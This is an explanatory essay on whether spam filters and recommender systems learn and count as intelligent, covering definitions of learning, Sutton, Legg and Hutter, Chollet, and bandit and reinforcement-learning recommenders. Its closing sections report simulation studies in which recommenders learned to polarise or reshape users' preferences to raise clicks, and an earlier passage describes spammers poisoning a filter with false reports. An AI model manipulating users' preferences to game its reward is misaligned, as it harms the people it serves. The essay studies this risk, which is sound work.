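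Unlike Mitchell, De Houwer and colleagues don't require the change to be an improvement. Suppose spammers open thousands of email accounts, send junk to them and mark it all as "not spam". A filter that counts these reports will let more junk through. By Mitchell's definition it has not learned to sort mail, because it sorts less accurately than before. It has still learned by the psychologists' definition, although the spammers deliberately taught it something false. The psychologists' definition seems closer to everyday usage, since we say that people learn bad habits.

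Defining learning by behaviour also has the well-known difficulty that learning may not show immediately. A rat that explores a maze without food may show no sign of learning until food appears, and then find its way to the food unusually quickly. De Houwer and colleagues accept such delays, but hold that nobody can claim learning has occurred until the behaviour has changed at least once. Lövdén and colleagues consider this too restrictive. In their definition, a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change as a result, in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information. They prefer "information" to "experience" because few people would accept that a computer experiences anything.

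De Houwer and colleagues define learning in terms of behaviour partly because changes inside an animal are so hard to observe. That reason applies much less to a spam filter. After nine rescues, anyone can see in the filter's memory that the number of good messages containing "prize" has risen from 1 to 10, and can calculate how it will treat the next such message before one arrives.

| What happens to the filter | Mitchell | De Houwer and colleagues, extended to machines | Lövdén and colleagues |
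|---|---|---|---|
| Users' corrections make it more accurate | Learning | Learning | Learning |
| Spammers' false reports make it less accurate | Not learning | Learning | Learning |
| The counts change, but no message has yet shown the effect | Not yet shown | Not yet shown | Learning |
| An engineer adds a better rule by hand | Not learning | Not learning | Not learning |

The definition by Lövdén and colleagues is harder to apply to recommenders that respond to recent actions while their parameters stay fixed, as Pinterest's home page did between retrainings. The model stayed the same, but the stored list of the user's last 100 actions changed, and the page reacted differently as a result. Whether the system changed therefore depends on whether it includes the list. Similarly, a person who writes down a phone number and then forgets it has retained the number only if the notebook counts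 as part of the system. On the psychologists' functional definition, the home page learned whether or not the list is included, because its behaviour changed in response to a pattern in what the user did.

### Does learning require understanding?

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu, Banerjee and Hummel took a much stricter view in 2018, arguing that machine learning is not "real learning". They take their standard from mathematics. According to Kodelja, they hold that an agent has really learned a function on the whole numbers only if it understands the function's formal definition, can produce the correct value for every number, and can prove that those values are correct. A student who has learned the doubling function, f(x) = 2x, can explain what doubling means, double any number and show why the answer is right. A neural network trained on numbers up to 1,000 might double 640 correctly, get 64,000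 wrong, and give no proof in either case.

The spam filter meets none of the conditions. It makes mistakes, it can't prove anything, and there is no formal definition of spam for it to understand, because people disagree about which emails are junk. But a person who becomes good at recognising junk mail would fail too, for much the same reasons. The conditions suit mathematics, which has exact definitions and proofs, but not most of what people learn.

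In 2019 Bringsjord and Govindarajulu gave a version that applies more widely. They require a learner to end up with knowledge, meaning a true belief for which it can express a convincing justification. A person might explain that they deleted a message because a stranger was promising them a prize. A spam filter could offer a justification of a sort by printing its calculation, in which the word "prize" multiplied the odds of spam by 40. It is much less plausible that the filter believes the message is spam.

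Kodelja replies that these conditions describe only the highest form of human learning. They would exclude conditioning, by which a dog comes to salivate at a light, yet almost nobody denies that animals learn. Some philosophers of education have said that a conditioned human hasn't learned anything, but Kodelja regards them as exceptions. On this view, machine learning is real learning, at the level of animal learning and the simpler kinds of human learning.

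Kodelja also argues that if the learning of Samuel's rote learner is as real as human rote learning, then the learning of more advanced programs must be real too. This argument is weaker than the comparison with animals, because it assumes that a program and a person who learn by rote are doing the same thing. Kodelja quotes the philosopher David Hamlyn, who says that even rote learning, in humans, requires an understanding of what is going on. A child who memorises a multiplication table knows that it is about numbers, and nothing similar is true of a program that stores board positions. The comparison with animals doesn't need that assumption, and it is enough to show that the strict conditions are too narrow to define learning in general.

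Parts of the strict view are also out of date. Its proponents found it hard to imagine that a machine could learn creative writing by producing stories, getting reactions and trying again. Developers now routinely train language models on people's preferences between their outputs, which has much in common with that process. Machine learning can now also help find proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof condition therefore still excludes the spam filter but no longer excludes all machine learning, although people can still dispute whether such a model understands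 what it proves.

### Whether the word misleads

Even if "learning" is a defensible word for what a spam filter does, it might lead people to expect too much. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that programmers give to parts of their programs and then treat as evidence of what those parts do. He suggested calling the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something. A spam filter might have a routine called "learn" that adds one to a count. Renaming it "add_one" wouldn't change how the filter sorts mail, but fewer people would wonder whether it was a step towards general intelligence. Kodelja makes the related point that it would be circular to argue that machine learning must be learning because the word is in the name.

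In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes what people think, using 815 adults in the United States. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommenders. For each technology, the researchers prepared one version that used human terms and another with the same content that avoided them. For example, one text called recommenders "smart engines", while its counterpart called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use to make predictions.

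The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues combined the answers into 13 measures and compared how much each one shifted in the two groups. They used Bayes factors, which show how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another and can therefore provide evidence for or against an effect. Among the 381 people who read about recommenders, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on ten measures and was inconclusive on three. When the researchers combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13.

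Some texts did change participants' views of AI. After reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI, another 97 people had a much lower opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. What a text said about AI apparently mattered more than whether it used human terms. Hou and colleagues caution that they tested only a single reading session, and that years of exposure to such language could have effects their experiment would miss. They also didn't ask whether recommenders can learn or understand, which is the belief McDermott complained about.

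Trzebiński, Marciniak and Kulczycka (2023), in *Online recommenders' anthropomorphism improves user response to hedonic and benefit-based product appeals*, did ask about learning. They had 250 young adults in Poland try a fictitious smartphone recommender. About half saw a version with the outline of a head and first-person messages such as "I have prepared a recommendation." The others saw impersonal messages and no head. People who used the humanlike version rated it as more able to learn. The humanlike features may have had an effect partly because they were in the product itself rather than in an article about it. Both experiments changed several things at once, so neither shows what people infer from the word "learn" alone.

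## What kind of learning does general intelligence require?

A spam filter that only counts words meets most definitions of learning, so those definitions can't show whether its learning matters for general intelligence. The answer depends on what intelligence is, which researchers describe very differently. Some look for purposeful behaviour, some for learning from the results of one's own actions, some for success in many environments, and some for efficient use of experience.

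A video recommender illustrates how much the choice matters. It predicts which videos a viewer will click on based on their history, shows the ones with the highest scores, and updates its parameters every few minutes.

### Purposeful behaviour

Cristianini claims that recommenders are more representative of AI agents than theorem provers are. In his reading of the field's history, researchers spent years trying to capture whatever makes things intelligent, then settled for building programs that behave purposefully. A classic theorem prover applies explicit rules of logic to the statements it is given, while a recommender relies on statistical patterns, acts without knowing how the viewer will respond, and uses the response to improve.

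Burr and colleagues turn this into a definition. An intelligent software agent is a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve its goals, and gathers information with which to update the model's parameters. A video recommender is their typical case. Its environment is the viewer, and its goal is to get clicks. In an idealised version, it picks the action with the highest expected utility:

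EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here a is an action (such as showing a video), s is the current state of the environment, and s′ is a state that might follow. P is the agent's estimate of how likely s′ is, and U is the value of reaching it. The sum covers every possible s′.

Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking on a tennis clip and a 1% chance of watching it to the end. For a jazz concert, the chances are 4% and 3%. If a click is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the clip has an expected utility of 0.10 and the concert 0.04, so the agent shows the clip. If only finishing a video is worth 1, the expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.03, so the agent shows the concert.

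By this standard the recommender is clearly an agent. Burr and colleagues say that the designer selects its utility function and keeps it fixed. This seems a weak reason to deny that the recommender has a purpose, since animals don't choose to find food rewarding either.

A more serious problem is that purposeful behaviour at one task is weak evidence of ability at any other. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) explains why people tend to miss this. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program may have no such ability. Burr and colleagues similarly concede that their own agents often rely on shortcuts that work only in a narrowly defined environment.

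This objection doesn't refute Cristianini's claim, which is about agents, because an agent need not be general. Chollet also admits that people are slow to see intelligence in anything unlike themselves. For example, they rarely see an octopus's camouflage as intelligent, even though it is complex and adaptable. Some of the resistance to calling a recommender intelligent may have the same cause. Still, a recommender can be a good example of an AI agent without being a good example of general intelligence.

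### Learning from a stream of experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agrees that intelligence needs goals, but puts more weight on where a system's knowledge comes from. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes experience as a lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward, and intelligence as changing the actions to increase the reward. In his account, the agent's knowledge is also about this stream, for example what will happen if it takes a certain action, so it can test its knowledge by waiting to see what happens.

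The recommender fits this description well. Its sensation is the viewer's recent history, its action is to show a video, and its reward is a click. If it predicts that 12% of viewers will click, it soon receives data on how many did.

Sutton also says that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. He is objecting to learning from examples of desired behaviour, which show what the learner should have done. Engineers usually train recommenders by supervised learning, but a click is a consequence of what the recommender showed, not an example of what it should have shown, so it counts as experience in Sutton's sense. The text that language models learn to predict does not, in his view, because it records what other people said and did.

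He also argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, least of all the habits and tastes of the particular people it will deal with. This argument fits recommenders even better, because those that are no longer updated become outdated for much the same reason.

Sutton's complete agent has four parts, however:

- a policy, which decides what to do in the present situation
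- a value function, which predicts how well things will go in the long run
- a perception component, which works out what the present situation is
- a transition model, which predicts the consequences of actions

A value function lets an agent learn from a distant reward. For example, someone who hopes to sell a start-up in ten years can treat anything that makes the sale more likely as a small reward now. A recommender that predicts only the next click has a policy and a simple form of perception, but it has no long-run value function and models no consequences beyond the viewer's next response.

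Sutton also doubts that current methods generalise well in recommenders or language models. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error, much as in the click prediction example. It finds parameters that solve the problems in the training data, but if several sets of parameters would do so, it does not favour one that will also work in new situations. When a network does generalise well, Sutton credits the researchers who tried different designs until one worked.

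A video recommender might fit its past data equally well by learning that certain viewers click on item 4,071 or by learning that they click on tennis. Only the second pattern helps it recommend a tennis clip uploaded this morning. Its ability to learn that pattern depends largely on whether an engineer has given it information about what the videos contain.

The abstract of Sutton's talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) lists what he thinks true intelligence needs. Agents must learn continually, plan with a model of the world, form high-level knowledge, and learn how to generalise instead of leaving that to their designers. The recommender clearly does only the first, so on Sutton's account it is the right kind of learner but a very incomplete one.

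Patel, who conducted the interview, made the main objection about a week later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argues that learning by imitation and learning from reward are continuous, so the difference between them can't separate mimicry from intelligence. Predicting the next word resembles reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one word. Imitation can also make learning from reward possible. Developers used rewards to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a model not trained on human writing would have produced almost no correct answers to reward.

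People depend on imitation too. In the interview, Patel gave the example of Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton replied that such copying is a small addition to the trial and error that all animals rely on. He also said that methods that learn from experience and make better use of growing computing power have always eventually outperformed methods built on human knowledge.

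The evidence so far favours Patel on the best starting point, since today's most capable general-purpose models began by predicting human text. But Patel accepts that Sutton has identified real gaps in those models, including their inability to keep learning on the job. If Patel is right about imitation, learning from consequences is still valuable, but a recommender's ability to do it is weaker evidence of intelligence than Sutton's account implies.

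### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took dozens of existing definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a website full of viewers. They then wrote the definition as a formula:

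Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent π. The sum covers every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. The other term weights the environment according to its complexity, K.

K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that fully describes the environment. The same measure applies to any string of symbols. A trillion zeros have a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have a very high K, because they have no pattern and the program has to contain nearly the whole list. Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight, so a K of 3 gives a weight of 1/8 and a K of 4 gives 1/16.

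Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Weighting environments by simplicity favours agents that make the simpler guess.

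Suppose there were only three environments, each with a K of 3:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video website | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.225 |

The generalist, which is mediocre everywhere, scores almost twice as much as the specialist, which is perfect at recommending videos and useless at everything else. In reality the gap would be far larger, because there are many more environments in which the specialist scores little or nothing. Describing a website with human viewers would also take a very long program, so the website's weight would be close to zero.

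Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the best action in the table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can learn basic regularities in almost any environment.

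It is also much like the click counter that ranked three mugs, except that it makes some random choices and isn't restricted to mugs. A recommender can have a far more sophisticated learning rule and still score lower, because its engineers have connected it only to viewers and videos. The rule that corrects click predictions would work just as well on predictions of rain if someone supplied the data. The rule is therefore more general than the product, and when people disagree about whether recommenders are narrow, some may be thinking of the rule and others of the product.

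Even a widely applicable rule can miss simple opportunities. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it then slides down and earns 16 times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only at the next reward never chooses to climb. A recommender that shows whatever is most likely to get a click has the same weakness.

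One of two technical objections to the formula is that no program can calculate K exactly for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Legg and Veness later developed an approximate version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The other is harder to answer. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose the video website has a K of 1 in another language, while the maze and the card game still have a K of 3. The website's weight rises to 0.5. The specialist now scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.45, so their order is reversed although neither agent has changed.

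Legg and Hutter thought the choice of language would make little difference to K as long as the language was reasonable. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, treats scores as relative to a fixed choice of language. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the choice is fairly harmless when a system only predicts a sequence, because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. There is no such guarantee for agents that act, and a bad choice can have drastic consequences. Attempts to single out a natural language have only led to another choice that raises the same problem.

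Others question the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a Kolmogorov complexity of 100 or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

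These objections matter a lot when comparing two broadly capable agents, but they make little difference to how recommenders score. A recommender would get a high score only if the measure used a language in which a website full of people was among the simplest things to describe. It would also score near the bottom on an unweighted average over any varied list of tasks.

### Efficient use of experience

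Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent achieves its results. An agent that did well everywhere by looking up answers in an impossibly large table would still be highly intelligent by their measure. Chollet thinks the method matters, because skill is only the product of intelligence, and a developer can get as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data.

Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen along with the right response. When it meets a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. In 2019, Chollet thought deep learning systems were much like this. OpenAI Five had beaten top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When the public got access to it, ordinary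 players found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Chollet therefore distinguishes levels of generalisation:

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar kind, after many similar examples | A program that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs |
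| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many different fields | Human beings |

The video recommender belongs at the local level. It regularly handles viewers and videos that are new to it, but its engineers expected them and designed it for them. Chollet thinks it matters whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise a system can get credit for its developers' foresight.

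His formula measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out some averaging and a factor for how much we value each task, the contribution of one task is:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution still missing if one starts with the system as built and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Priors are the share built into the system from the start. Experience is the relevant information the system gains as it learns, measured on the same scale.

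Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so they would get the same result on a test of skill alone. Both start with priors of 0.1, but the first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9. The first then scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.4.

Nobody has calculated this figure for a real recommender, but it would probably be low. Google's ad model had trained on more than 100 billion examples by 2022. That number overstates the model's experience, because Chollet's formula doesn't count repetition that teaches a system nothing new. But the generalisation difficulty is also low, because future clicks mostly resemble past ones.

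A recommender can adapt to a new viewer after a handful of clicks only because it has already learned from a huge number of other viewers. In Chollet's terms, that earlier training counts as priors if we treat each viewer as a separate task, and as experience if we treat recommendation as one task. His measure of learning efficiency divides by the sum of priors and experience, so the earlier training lowers the recommender's score in either case.

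The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that this is all the word means. Chollet, who defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, accepts that many definitions may be valid and says that his is meant to be useful for research.

A more practical objection is that Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, in which a person or program has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). Recent results give this objection some force. In March 2026, Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. People could solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored below 1%.

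By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but not general intelligence, because the games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

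Chollet's theory also helps explain how a score can rise faster than intelligence. Once developers know a test's format, they can train a system to do well on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported on a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 had improved much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results show why one type of puzzle can't establish how intelligent a system is, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained the model for the format. The problem is more with the tests than with Chollet's definition of intelligence. A better test would be unlikely to make a recommender look more intelligent, because choosing videos is the only task it can attempt.

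### One recommender, four verdicts

People who disagree about whether the recommender is intelligent may agree on every fact about it. It has a goal, it learns from the results of its actions, it does one job, and it needs a vast amount of data. Their disagreement is about which of these facts matters most.

Breadth and efficiency seem to be better standards for general intelligence, because breadth deals directly with a wide range of tasks and efficiency with unfamiliar ones. Purpose and learning from experience could still be necessary. Legg and Hutter's formula includes purpose, since each term in its sum measures an agent's success at one goal in one environment. A recommender succeeds at its own goal in its own environment, so it scores on very few of the terms.

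| Account | Main proponents | Verdict on the recommender | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful behaviour | Cristianini; Burr and colleagues | Favourable | It chooses actions to reach a goal and updates its model from the results |
| Learning from a stream of experience | Sutton | Favourable, with large gaps | It learns from what follows its own actions, but has little ability to plan and relies on engineers to make it generalise well |
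| Success in many environments | Legg and Hutter | Unfavourable | It earns reward in one environment and almost nothing elsewhere |
| Efficient use of experience | Chollet | Unfavourable | It needs a huge amount of data to handle new cases of a familiar kind |

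## Do they learn from the effects of their own actions?

By Sutton's account, recommenders deserve credit for learning from the consequences of their actions, but how much depends on the method. Many learn to predict clicks from a log of what earlier versions showed and how people responded. Some also experiment, showing an item partly to collect data on how people react, and a few count what users do over the following hours as part of the result. The more a method experiments and counts later behavior, the closer it comes to learning by acting, and the more reasonable it is to ask whether the system could learn to change its users instead of serving them.

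### What a click log leaves out

The choices that recommendation systems and spam filters make limit the data they can learn from later. A news site that shows a reader one headline finds out whether the reader clicks on it, but never how the same reader would have responded to the others. Similarly, when a spam filter puts a good message in the spam folder, the mistake goes uncorrected unless the user looks there. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was.

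A system can learn some facts only by trying something. In a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast, the computer scientist John Langford gave the example of news about Ukraine, which interests him because his wife is from there. A simulated reader would not reveal that interest, so a recommender could discover it only by showing him an article about Ukraine.

Suppose a site has shown headline A 100 times and got 5 clicks, and headline B 10 times and got none. A system that always picks the headline with the best record will show only A from now on, so B's record can never improve. But ten showings are weak evidence. If B's true click rate were 10%, twice A's, it would still get no clicks in its first ten showings about 35% of the time.

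Exploration means trying an option whose value is uncertain in order to find out how good it is. The simplest method is to show a random headline on a small share of visits. A more economical one adds a bonus for uncertainty to each headline's record and shows the headline with the highest total. In a well-known version of this rule, the score of headline i is:

mean + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

The mean is the share of showings that led to a click, nᵢ is the number of times the site has shown this headline, and n is the number of showings of all headlines together. Here n is 110, so the scores are:

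A: 0.05 + √(2 × ln 110 / 100) ≈ 0.36

B: 0 + √(2 × ln 110 / 10) ≈ 0.97

The site shows B. Its score of 0.97 is more like an optimistic guess at how good B could be, given how little data the site has on it, than an estimate of its click rate. If the next reader ignores B, the score falls to about 0.93, and if the reader clicks, it rises to about 1.02. If nobody ever clicked on B, the rule would show it 65 more times before going back to A. At A's click rate, the site would lose about three clicks in finding out whether B is better.

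### Taking the reader into account

Problems of this kind are called bandit problems, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") a gambler must choose between without knowing their payouts. A contextual bandit picks an action for the present situation, receives the reward for that action only, and uses it to update its future choices. For a news site, the situation includes who the reader is.

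Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed such a method for the featured article on Yahoo's front page. They described each reader with six numbers, five of which measured how closely the reader resembled each of five groups. For every article, the program estimated the chance of a click from these numbers and added a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus depended on the reader as well as the article. If thousands of young readers but hardly any retired ones had seen an article, the bonus would be small for another young reader and large for a retired one.

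Testing a bandit on old data is hard because the log contains no result for an article that the site didn't show. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles on a sample of visits. They replayed the log to each program. If the program picked the article that Yahoo had shown, they counted the result and let the program learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 would count. The method discards most of the data, but it gives a fair estimate of how the program would have done on live traffic, provided one visit doesn't affect the next.

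The test used about 36 million visits. A simple program that explored at random and ignored who the reader was got 1.60 times as many clicks as choosing articles at random. The contextual bandit got 1.80 times as many, 12.5% more than the simple program. It also beat a program that knew in advance which articles would be most popular overall, which got 1.62 times as many. When the programs could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of the bandit that shared some of its weights between articles did 20% better than the simple program, because clicks on one article also improved its estimates for others.

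Langford, who also worked on the Yahoo study, said that contextual bandits were in use in many places by 2019. Microsoft Research had tried them on the Xbox home screen. Langford's colleague Rafah Hosn said that the system, which used 6 million events a day, began with no training and was working well within a couple of hours.

Contextual bandits learn from the effects of their actions, but only the immediate ones. They optimise the reward for the next action and do not account for how the article a reader sees today might affect what that reader wants tomorrow.

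### Rewards that arrive hours later

Reinforcement learning can take later rewards into account. Suppose a short clip would give a reward of 1, but the viewer would leave after watching it. A documentary would give a reward of only 0.6, but would lead the viewer to another video with a reward of 0.9. Engineers choose a discount factor, γ (gamma), which sets how much the next reward counts compared with the present one. If γ is 0, the clip has the higher value, 1 compared with 0.6. If γ is 0.9, the documentary has the higher value, because 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.41.

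Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Their model gives each of millions of videos a probability of being recommended, based on the user's past activity. Training raises a video's probability in proportion to the reward that followed when YouTube recommended it. The reward reflects the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, and is zero if the user doesn't click on the video.

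A program that learns to play Go can test every new idea in a game against itself, but YouTube's model had to learn mainly from data that earlier versions and other recommenders had collected. Engineers call this off-policy learning, and it can lead the new model to copy the earlier systems' choices. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with ten imaginary items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new model chooses each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. The best item (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10) both get 10, so the model recommends them equally often and favours the mediocre ones in between.

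The correction gives more weight to actions that the old system rarely took:

weight = probability under the new model / probability under the old system

If the new model would recommend a video 2% of the time and the old system did so 0.5% of the time, each record of that video counts four times as much. In the simulation, this weighting was enough for the model to settle on the best item. The real site had no record of the old probabilities, so a second part of the model estimated them from the log.

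Chen and colleagues then tested the method on YouTube's users, comparing randomly selected groups:

| Change to the recommender | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Include data from exploration in training | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correct for what earlier systems showed | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapt the correction to a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

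*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added up, because each successful change became part of the baseline for the next test. The gains are small, though 0.85% of the time people spend on YouTube is a lot of time. The gain from exploration came from randomising recommendations for only 5% of users, and the randomness had no measurable effect on how long people watched. With the correction, the share of recommendations from outside the items the old system recommended most nearly tripled, so the model had stopped copying its predecessor.

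The method still learns only roughly from long-term effects. If a viewer watched a documentary and then three more videos, the log shows what happened when the old system chose those three, but the new model might have chosen others. An exact correction would multiply together the weights for all the later recommendations. If each weight were 2, a sequence of ten recommendations would count 1,024 times, and a few such sessions would dominate the training. Chen and colleagues therefore corrected only for the recommendation in question and capped its weight at about 20. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to several steps, but its model also learns entirely from stored sessions and can't test its own recommendations during training.

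### How common are these methods now?

Large recommenders seem to use reinforcement learning much less often than ordinary click prediction. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote that web-scale systems commonly use supervised learning, and that deployment of reinforcement learning "remains scarce". They attributed this to the difficulty of exploring hundreds of millions of items and the expense and risk of replacing a working system. They were promoting a solution to both problems, but as Pinterest engineers they were also well placed to know.

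Even where a company uses reinforcement learning, that method may determine only part of the result. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) reviewed 228 papers on methods that companies had tested on live users. It describes systems that narrow the options in several stages, because a single model can't examine millions of items closely in the time available. YouTube's reinforcement learning model was one of many that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked them.

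RecoMind avoids experimenting on real people during training by using an existing click prediction model to simulate users. A second model recommends items to the simulated user and learns from the predicted responses which choices lead to the most reward over a whole session. In a live test on a video streaming platform, the trained model increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.8%, and made sessions with at least ten interactions 4.7% longer.

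That is a much larger gain than YouTube's, though ten seconds is a low threshold and the two companies measured different things. The model had learned by acting, but on simulated users whose reactions came from a log. The description of each user's general interests stayed fixed during a session, and only the list of recent items and reactions changed. If real people's tastes shift in ways the click model doesn't predict, training in such a simulator can't reveal those shifts.

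### The claim that they learn to change people

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender could learn to change people so that they become easier to predict. Someone with varied tastes might click on half of what a site offers, while someone who reads only angry articles about one subject might click on nearly every article of that kind. A system rewarded for clicks would do better with the second person. If its recommendations can turn the first sort of person into the second, it could learn to do this to get more clicks, without anyone programming it to manipulate people. A similar worry applies to chatbots trained on users' approval.

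For this to happen, recommendations must affect what people want, training must reward the system for the later benefits, and the system must find a strategy that works. Three groups of researchers have studied this possibility in simulations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built the simplest example. Their program made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, centrist and right-wing news source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation also included a form of polarisation, based on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

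The program trained on five such users by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each action. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and switched to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it recommended what they already liked. The same pattern appeared with users who weren't in the training set. The program received only the number of articles it had shown from each source and the number of clicks they got, so it needed no explicit representation of anyone's opinions.

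A rough calculation shows why such a strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles raise a strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 60%. Showing each of the eight loses 0.3 clicks on average, or 2.4 in total. If 22 recommendations remain, the system gains 22 × 0.2 = 4.4 clicks, which more than makes up for the loss. If only ten remain, it gains 2 clicks, fewer than the 2.4 it lost.

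In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, used a more elaborate model of the user. Simulated users gradually adjusted their preferences to suit what they expected to see, and those with certain preferences chose more predictably than others. One recommender learned to maximise engagement over the whole interaction and another only at the next step. Carroll and colleagues scored the items people chose by their preferences at the time, and again by the preferences they had started with:

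| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained on the whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Trained on the whole interaction, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned further ahead got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they were easy to please. Judged by their original preferences, what they ended up choosing had no value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat.

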